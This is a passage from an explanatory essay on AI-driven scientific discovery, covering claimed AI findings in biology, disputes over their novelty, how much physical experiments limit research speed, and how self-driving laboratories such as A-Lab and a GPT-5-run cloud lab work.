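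Robin's creators wrote that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. But in 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues had linked the enzyme that ripasudil blocks to macular degeneration, through its effect on immune cells, so the proposal was not an entirely new approach to the disease. Nobody has shown that ripasudil slows vision loss in patients, which would take a clinical trial.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw Robin as a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". That is fair if "involved" includes writing instructions for people, since human researchers grew the cells, added the drugs and ran the instruments.

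### Designed proteins

The Virtual Lab, built by James Zou's group at Stanford with researchers at Biohub, designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Its agents, all versions of GPT-4o, acted as a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic. They chose to modify four nanobodies known to bind to the virus that causes Covid-19 so that they would also bind to newer variants. They selected existing programs, including AlphaFold, and wrote code to connect them. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, John Pak, whose laboratory worked with the agents, calls their plan creative but also very reasonable.

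The agents' pipeline selected 92 modified nanobodies. People made them and measured how well they and the four originals bound to the virus's spike protein. Two of the 92 bound better to a recent variant and still bound strongly to the original virus. The programs had scored all 92 as promising, so the researchers couldn't have picked out those two without the measurements. A nanobody that binds to the spike still may not prevent infection.

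More recent models have had higher success rates on a related task. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed new proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14 of them when outside laboratories tested the designs. Most of the individual designs failed, but between 22% and 35% worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. The typical figure comes from other projects, whose targets may have been harder or easier, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

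### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system of molecules in viruses that infect bacteria. The main component is a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Its gene is next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also contains a row of repeats.

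Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe how Claude agents started with data that other people had collected and searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Anthropic's scientists asked for new reverse transcriptase systems and supplied five examples of the enzymes. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, with no human input along the way. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

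While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent reported a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Finding the pattern is better evidence of AI's usefulness than the speed of the search, because a conventional program finds only the features it was written to detect.

Some of the physical evidence came from a published experiment from 2022, in which other researchers infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria with such a virus and recorded the RNA. Claude retrieved these data, which showed that RNA from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The rest came from Anthropic's own scientists, who then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs. Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that humans did all the laboratory work.

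These measurements made it much less likely that the repeats were meaningless DNA. They didn't show what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, says the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing.

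Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives his account. He first found the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. His group hadn't published its findings but had shared them with Claude, along with drafts of his dissertation and a paper. It had also analysed the same 2022 RNA data a year before Anthropic's announcement. In Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he says that Claude also had access to some of the group's files and messages.

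Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. Mestre says he can't prove his work reached the model. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and the lead author used to work with Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

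The evidence supports Mestre's claim to have found the systems first. The New York Times saw messages and figures that documented his work, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. It is harder to establish whether Claude found them independently, because Anthropic's report didn't give the exact prompts, which would show how much direction the agents had. Ruling out a leak would also require an outside check of the training data. A 2023 patent filing that names Mestre as a co-inventor may also have provided a public clue. It covers the enzymes, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, but it may not mention the repeats beside the enzymes.

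Mestre also disagrees about what the system is. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says it's nothing like CRISPR and calls it a retron, a known type of system in which the enzyme makes DNA from a nearby RNA template. An experiment could help settle this by testing whether infected cells contain DNA copied from the short RNAs, as they should if he is right.

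### Seven vaults from 44 genes

Anthropic's next biology result depended even more on the laboratory. Animal cells contain thousands of vaults, which are hollow protein structures whose purpose is unknown. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible vault proteins in bacteria, viruses and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Scientists had seen similar sequences before but couldn't confirm that the proteins form vaults.

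Claude helped choose 44 genes. The researchers put them into *E. coli* bacteria, and 15 produced protein they could purify. An electron microscope showed that seven of those proteins formed structures like vaults. The team also determined the detailed structure of one from a virus. It contained 96 copies of its protein instead of the 78 in a human vault, and was shaped more like an egg than a lemon.

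Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, wasn't surprised by the search results and considered the experimental confirmation the real advance. Claude also helped cut the time to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, though some of its other ideas led to useless experiments. Mestre complained again because he had been using Claude to write software that models how similar proteins assemble into vaults. Anthropic again denied that his work had played any part.

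### Successes without a count of failures

In these cases an AI could propose an idea from existing records, but in biology the AI's confidence in an idea was never enough to confirm it. Companies choose which results to announce, so the published cases probably make AI proposals look more reliable than they are.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find its ten mathematical results of August 2026 would have cost about $2,000 in total. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitted to failures on other major problems, and that the company hasn't disclosed how many there were or what they cost. Without the number of failures, the success rate can't be calculated.

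FrontierMath Erdős avoids this selection effect because it fixed its list of problems beforehand and counted every failure. At $300 for each of 68 problems, Astra's two solutions would have cost up to about $10,000 each. Those problems may be harder than the ten in OpenAI's announcement, so selection may not explain all of the difference in cost. Among the biology results, the protein designs and the vaults are more informative than most because Anthropic reported how many candidates failed, but nobody outside the company knows how many other projects it tried and didn't announce.

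A false claim in biology can go undetected until somebody repeats the experiment, whereas Lean rejects a false proof immediately. The biology results also come from quick tests, in which researchers put existing drugs on cultured cells, or had bacteria make new proteins and checked whether these bound or assembled. A drug that prevents dementia over 20 years couldn't have been confirmed yet, even if an AI had correctly proposed it in 2025.

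## How much physical experiments limit the speed of AI-driven research

Even if future AI systems think thousands of times faster than people, slow tests such as dementia trials could still limit the speed of research. How much they limit it depends on how much of a project's time physical work takes, and how much of that time better thinking can save.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2008 that the tests would set the pace. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticised the idea of the Singularity, a time when self-improving machines quickly solve every technical problem. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues as follows:

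1. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading all the published research and thinking about it, because we don't have enough of the right data.
2. Getting those data takes a great many experiments.
3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism.
4. So a superhuman AI would have ideas at once but would have to wait for results.

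He expects simulations of cells to help, but says that people would have to check them against real cells, and that this checking could go only as fast as the real cells do.

Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine. Solving protein folding that quickly looks less far-fetched than it did in 2008, because AlphaFold can quickly predict the shapes of many proteins. But AlphaFold can do this only because it learned from measured structures. It is less believable that the proteins would work the first time, since most of the binding proteins that Claude designed in 2026 failed in the laboratory.

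Kelly overstates his case when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using old data, and nobody knows how many other discoveries could be made from existing data. But the third step of the argument holds even if many could. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps a lot. He denies only that the results will be instant, so he and the optimists mostly disagree about how large the speed-up will be.

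### Using thought to save time on tests

*If Anyone Builds It* agrees that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. But it lists several ways they could shorten the wait, some of which need new equipment.

| Method | Example | New physical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing data | Mercury's orbit | None |
| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | Testing relativity with clocks on satellites instead of waiting for an eclipse | Often a new instrument |
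| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | Screening drugs on cells instead of animals | More equipment and materials |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | Changing hundreds of variables in one experiment | Little, if the equipment can already do it |
| Build a device that does the experiments faster | A bacterium engineered to make all the drugs on a list | The device itself |
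| Build something that works whichever hypothesis is true | A satellite designed for two theories of time | A more complicated product |

Running tests in parallel can work well. If a quick test is right 70% of the time and the tests make their mistakes independently, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. But 25 tests on cultured cells can all be wrong about patients in the same way, because cell cultures have no liver or immune system.

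The satellite example supports the argument less than it seems to. The GPS test satellite launched in 1977 had an atomic clock and a circuit that could correct for relativity. Engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched the correction on. The page wrongly says that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one of which used Einstein's theory. The engineers could launch before they had the answer, but they still did the test. The method also works better for choosing between two theories than among a thousand possible causes of a disease.

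The page also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget after its scientists kept improving their methods and equipment. This is good evidence that clever people can ease a bottleneck, but they did it partly with faster sequencing machines, and the project still took 13 years.

### How large the speed-up could be

The same page compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of riding to the shop and back on a horse and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, so the trip takes 1.2 hours. That makes it 2.5 times as fast, not ten. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If physical work takes a share p of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, then:

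speed-up = 1 / [p + (1 − p) / s]

With p = 0.3 and s = 1,000, the speed-up is 1 / (0.3 + 0.0007), or about 3.3. Infinitely fast thought would hardly increase it. But if the AI also chooses its experiments so well that the physical work takes a tenth of the time, the speed-up is 1 / (0.03 + 0.0007), or about 33.

| Physical share of time (p) | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster, physical work 10 times faster |
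|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 503 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 92 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

When physical work takes up most of the time, faster thinking alone barely speeds up research, and nearly all the benefit comes from shortening the physical work. A tenfold cut is realistic for some kinds of chemistry. Human Progress' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* reports that automated laboratories have revealed more about a catalytic reaction in five days than researchers usually learn in six months. But it also says these laboratories mostly do experiments that are relatively easy to automate.

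The formula assumes that researchers stop thinking while an experiment runs. If they plan the next experiment while they wait, as people often do, faster thought saves even less time. The formula also describes a single project. A field that runs 1,000 projects in parallel gets more results each year, although no single project finishes sooner.

### What takes the time

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on the benefits AI could bring, gives rough estimates of how long biology experiments take. Growing cells or waiting for a reaction can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years, or decades if they measure long-term outcomes.

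These times add up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Twenty rounds of a two-week cell experiment take 40 weeks. An AI that chose experiments well enough to need only five rounds would finish in ten weeks, but even a perfect choice would require one round, which takes two weeks.

Research on ageing is slower still. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, and a trial of human lifespan could outlast the people running it. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows early on whether a treatment is working. Researchers could then judge a drug after months instead of decades. But they would first need to know that the biomarker predicts how long people live. Old blood samples from people who have since died could help establish this, so existing data might save decades of waiting. The samples still wouldn't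 show that improving the biomarker with a drug also lengthens life.

Design can already be a tiny part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Manufacturing, testing and official review took another 340 days. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved two days out of 342. The design took so little time because scientists had already spent years learning to stabilise the same protein in related viruses, and better reasoning might have shortened those years.

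Larger trials can sometimes be faster. Moderna's main Covid vaccine trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and had to continue until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved that wait. But the US regulator also wanted researchers to follow at least half of the volunteers for two months after their last dose, and recruiting more people wouldn't have shortened that period. Amodei says Covid vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. Approving them that quickly would have meant cutting this safety check.

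He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group of a trial is:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average benefit of the drug and σ is how much outcomes vary between patients. If the benefit is a tenth of σ, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If it is half of σ, 64 are enough. Much better drugs designed by AI would therefore need smaller trials, though a drug meant to work for ten years would still need a long trial.

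In particle physics, much of the delay comes from construction. The Large Hadron Collider was approved in 1994 and first circulated a beam in 2008. Amodei thinks that because the existing data is limited, superintelligent physicists might not do drastically better than today's, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

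- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery take time, and many experiments have to come one after another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, clinical trial rules and habits.
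- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. He forecasts that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments would have to go right the first time.

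He bases the forecast on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, like CRISPR gene editing or new kinds of microscope. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

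The CRISPR example is weaker than he suggests. In 2005, researchers realised from matches between CRISPR DNA and viral DNA that bacteria use CRISPR against viruses. They couldn't have found many of those matches in the 1980s, when laboratories had sequenced few viruses. An experiment confirmed the idea in 2007. So collecting data took up at least some of the 25 years.

Under the speed-up formula, the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts is possible only if the remaining physical work takes no more than a tenth of the original time. If physical work now takes half the time in biology, AI would have to make it at least five times faster and make the thinking nearly instant. This might happen through parallel experiments and better tools, as Amodei expects, but his essay includes no measurements of it. He calls his predictions guesses. It's also too soon to check them, because they start from the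 arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026.

In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic on LessWrong argues that Amodei is too cautious. The critic sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the level of the best humans, and expects systems that are far smarter, faster and more numerous. Amodei had addressed a similar objection in a footnote, where he said that AI probably would help build better AI, but that limits other than intelligence would make the effect smaller than people imagine. For biology, the objection matters only if much smarter systems could further reduce the time physical experiments take, since faster thinking alone would add little.

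Amodei has since put more emphasis on AI improving itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes him as saying that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one. In 2026 his company, Anthropic, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that an AI able to develop its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. But AI improving itself would not by itself shorten an experiment that has to follow mice over their lifetimes.

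### Weak links

Economists have a similar idea, the weak link. If every step in a process is essential, the steps that improve slowest end up determining the pace of the whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example from AI development. Training a model involves two necessary processes, and AI can improve only the second. If their costs add up, the overall efficiency A depends on the two separate efficiencies like this:

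1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 2, overall efficiency, A, is 1. If AI makes the second process 1,000 times as efficient, A rises only to 1.998. A further 1% improvement in the second process would have raised A by about 0.5% at the start, but after the thousandfold increase it raises A by only about 0.001%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is fast at first and then stalls until AI starts to improve the first process too.

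The result depends on the assumption that thought can't take the place of experiments. Economists often use a different formula, in which more of one input can always make up for less of another:

output = thought^0.7 × experiments^0.3

In this formula, 1,000 times as much thought with the same experiments gives about 126 times the output, compared with 3.3 times in Amdahl's law with p = 0.3. Amdahl's law fits Kelly's view, and this formula is closer to the view on the *If Anyone Builds It* site. This formula is hard to believe over such a wide range, because thought can't add information that the measurements lack. But a field whose old data nobody has analysed well might follow the formula for a while.

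### The queue for the laboratory

By 2026, several researchers were reporting that AI produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes an article in *Science* that August in which Milad Abolhasani, who builds self-driving laboratories at North Carolina State University, discusses this widening gap. According to the newspaper, he suggests connecting laboratories so that they can learn from each other's results and repeat fewer experiments.

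The preprint *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a result takes almost no time or money, with biology, where a test is slow and expensive and often settles only part of the question. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, likewise says that AI has sped up the design of molecules and that a lack of ideas isn't what limits their practical use.

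In a yeast study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers tested only some of the hypotheses that an AI system generated. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about only five of the amino acids, even though robots did much of the physical work.

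Automating the laboratory may not eliminate the wait for experiments. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, say that AI can automate planning and analysis, but that final validation still depends on real experiments, and that bottlenecks remain even when a self-driving laboratory runs them. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, wants a robotic platform that could run 1,000 experiments at once. This would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to build the platform and supply it with samples.

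A long queue doesn't prove that testing is the main problem, because most of the ideas in it may be bad. The essay *What would it take for AI to discover penicillin* argues that good ideas are still the bottleneck, since a good one can be worth a million experiments. The two views are compatible:

discoveries per month = tests per month × share of tests that succeed

Anandkumar argues that more ideas of the same quality only lengthen the queue for testing. But if a laboratory tests 100 ideas a month and a better AI raises the share that work from 1% to 10%, the laboratory makes ten discoveries a month instead of one. Once the AI stops getting better at choosing ideas, only more or faster tests will increase the rate of discovery.

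### AI research as computational experiment

Experiments in AI research are mostly training runs, which need no cells or animals and which AI can start, watch and analyse. The limit on this research is computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only about 10% on the final training of its models.

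Some of these experiments are much slower than others. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, says it's expensive to test whether a change to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, will work at full scale. Improving the prompts or software around a finished model is much cheaper, so AI agents may do well at that first.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any increase in people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

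return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

The first is about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, which means tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

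Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain per point has been at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

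It is unclear whether a shortage of computing power would stop such an acceleration. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies could replace experiments with more research labour, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, testing an idea will take more and more computing power. *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the Cunningham paper's authors at METR, which evaluates AI systems, says that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

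Computing power also depends on physical work, namely making chips and building data centres. But companies can buy more chips, and the world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More chips let researchers run more training experiments at once and can speed up some individual runs, whereas spending more on a mouse study doesn't make the mice age faster.

An acceleration in AI research might not carry over to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, are more likely to accelerate soon than broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Some broad abilities may depend on data that AI companies don't have. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* gives the example of data on how to operate factory machines, though it concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion of AI progress,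 not prevent it. AI could therefore become much better at software and mathematics within a few years, while a biologist using it would still have to wait two weeks for her cells to grow.

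## What laboratory automation does without general-purpose robots

Nobody can speed up the cells, but much of the work around them is routine, such as measuring out liquids, moving plates, starting instruments and recording the readings. Machines built for these steps can do them all night. In a self-driving laboratory, they can also run many rounds of experiments without waiting for a person to decide what to do next.

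### One cycle, step by step

A very simple self-driving laboratory appears in Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. A small robot had red, yellow and blue food colouring, water, and a target to match. The target was a set of three absorbances, which measure how strongly a mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. The task was to find the volumes x₁ to x₄ of the four liquids that solve:

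minimise ‖S(x) − y‖, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 250 microlitres

Here y is the target, and the bars mean the distance between the two sets of absorbances. S(x) stands for physically making mixture x and measuring it, not for a formula, so the only way to find its value is to run the experiment. There are about 2.7 million possible mixtures if volumes are rounded to the nearest microlitre, and the robot could make 48.

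Before each choice, the software needs a representation of what is known so far. Qin and colleagues used Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the absorbance of every possible mixture with a margin of error. The margin is narrow near mixtures the robot has already tested and wide elsewhere. A representation can leave out important differences between mixtures. The plate reader had filters for only three wavelengths, so two mixtures that differed only at other wavelengths could give the same readings.

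The software then has to choose a mixture. It used a version of a rule called expected improvement, which favours mixtures likely to beat the best result so far. For a mixture with predicted error μ and uncertainty σ, when the lowest error so far is b:

EI = (b − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (b − μ) / σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. Suppose the best error so far is 0.10. A mixture with a predicted error of 0.09, give or take 0.01, has an expected improvement of about 0.011. One with a predicted error of 0.12, give or take 0.06, has about 0.015. The software would try the second mixture, although its predicted error is higher, because it has more chance of being much better. (Expected information gain, by contrast, counts only what the experimenter would learn.) The rule doesn't always work. For one of three targets,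 the software settled on a narrow range of reddish mixtures and never matched the target.

Next, software translates the choice into machine instructions, such as picking up a pipette tip and drawing 40 microlitres from the red reservoir. A small error here can ruin the experiment. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The machines carried out the design, and every well it covered contained only two sugars.

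More ordinary problems can interrupt the experiment itself. At A-Lab, the automated laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container stops the work. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that an alert then wakes a graduate student, who checks the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem.

A failure that stops the machines is easy to notice, but *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists others that leave them running, including contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift. If a partly blocked tip delivers 30 microlitres of dye instead of 50, the plate reader will accurately measure the wrong mixture. When the software updates its model, it will record that reading under 50 microlitres, which will make its later choices worse. Researchers can guard against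 this with repeats and controls. In the GPT-5 study, each plate had four copies of every mixture and wells with known amounts of the product.

Qin and colleagues' robot took about five minutes per cycle, or four hours for 48 mixtures, without human intervention. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5 in place of the conventional software, without telling it that the problem was about colour. Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The conventional software took 21 and 34 for the first two and failed on the third. Claude always began by testing equal volumes of the four liquids and then each liquid alone, which was a good start because the absorbances of dilute dyes roughly add up. The conventional software spent its first 12 tests on random mixtures. Each method had only one run per target, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is better in general.

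### Robot scientists and enzymes

Self-driving laboratories are older than language models. King, who led the work on the early systems Adam and Eve, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by repeatedly forming its own hypotheses and running experiments to test them.

Adam investigated which genes code for certain enzymes in yeast. Biochemists knew that yeast had these enzymes but hadn't identified the genes. Adam used a logical model of yeast's chemistry and looked for yeast genes resembling those that code for the same enzymes in other species. It then predicted how a strain without a candidate gene would grow when given particular nutrients, and grew the strain to check. It could start more than 1,000 growth experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.

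In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that had no earlier evidence. For another six, the team found strong evidence already in the literature. Adam had treated those enzymes as unsolved because its database was incomplete. People confirmed some of its conclusions by hand, and a technician had to add supplies and take away waste.

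Eve, which King's team described in 2015, looked for drugs. It tested some of the compounds in a collection, built a statistical model of what the successful ones had in common, and used the model to choose which to test next, whereas a conventional screen tests every compound. Eve's results included evidence that TNP-470, a compound developed against cancer, blocks an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. King sees Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories because Eve searched for the best result, while Adam tested explicit explanations.

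SAMPLE, a system from Philip Romero's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran a search like Eve's, but for enzymes. In work published in 2024, four copies of the software independently looked for a more heat-tolerant version of a sugar-cutting enzyme. They could choose from 1,352 sequences, all combinations of DNA pieces that the researchers had prepared. Machines joined the pieces, made the protein, heated it and measured how much still worked. The four copies searched in different ways, but after testing only a small share of the sequences, each found enzymes that tolerated temperatures at least 12°C higher than the natural ones it started with.

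A group at the University of Illinois later chose from a less restricted set of sequences. Singh and Lane (2025) report improving two enzymes in four weeks, making fewer than 500 variants of each. One became 16 times as active in the desired reaction, and the other 26 times as active at neutral pH. People still had to choose the enzymes and supply an activity test that the machines could run. Enzymes suit this method because machines can measure their activity from a change in colour or fluorescence.

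### A-Lab's 36 compounds

A-Lab shows how much can depend on the measuring step. It makes inorganic powders, which are harder for machines to handle than liquids because they clump and flow unevenly. One station weighs and mixes the ingredients, another heats them in one of four furnaces, and a third grinds the product and measures it with X-rays. Robotic arms move samples between stations.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave an autonomous laboratory a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes for each compound. If none of them produced a sample that was more than half target compound, a second program suggested others.

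That second program learned from failures. Powders tend to react two at a time, so it recorded which pairs had reacted and what they had formed. In one case, the ingredients had turned into two intermediate compounds so stable that little energy was left to drive the final reaction. The program found a route through a different intermediate, which left almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%. It also used its records to skip recipes that would lead to intermediates already observed, which removed up to 80% of the possible experiments.

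The original paper claimed that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Chemists led by Robert Palgrave at University College London and Leslie Schoop at Princeton examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab hadn't made any new materials. A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. If two metals alternate in a regular pattern, the crystal also produces some faint reflections. These disappear when the metals are mixed at random, but the strong reflections look much the same. The critics argued that many of A-Lab's supposedly new compounds, like some of GNoME's, were actually known compounds whose metals are mixed at random.

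*Nature* eventually published an *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had re-analysed the X-ray data by hand and that independent reviewers had assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. They confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and found the other four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets. They also said that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

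The correction answers only part of the objection, because it counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. A critic could accept all 36 identifications by that standard and still say that some of the products were known materials. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that a self-driving laboratory's results can show that it made or improved a target under stated criteria, but don't automatically show that the product is new or useful.

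A-Lab relied heavily on existing knowledge. Of the 36 compounds, 30 came from recipes based on the literature, and only six needed the program that learned from failures. A-Lab also failed to make two compounds that people then made by regrinding its leftover samples and heating them to a higher temperature. Chemists do this routinely, but the software couldn't select these steps.

### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

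Researchers can run experiments on machines they don't own by using a cloud laboratory. They send instructions over the internet, and the laboratory runs the experiment and sends back the data. SAMPLE used one such laboratory, and Ginkgo Bioworks runs another in Boston. Ginkgo's is made of carts that each hold one instrument. An arm on each cart moves plates in and out of the instrument, and a track carries the plates between carts.

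OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients, the machines mixed them and measured the results, and GPT-5 used those results to design the next batch. Over six months, Smith and colleagues tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford and cost $698 a gram. It also made 27% more protein per litre. Jewett calls the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

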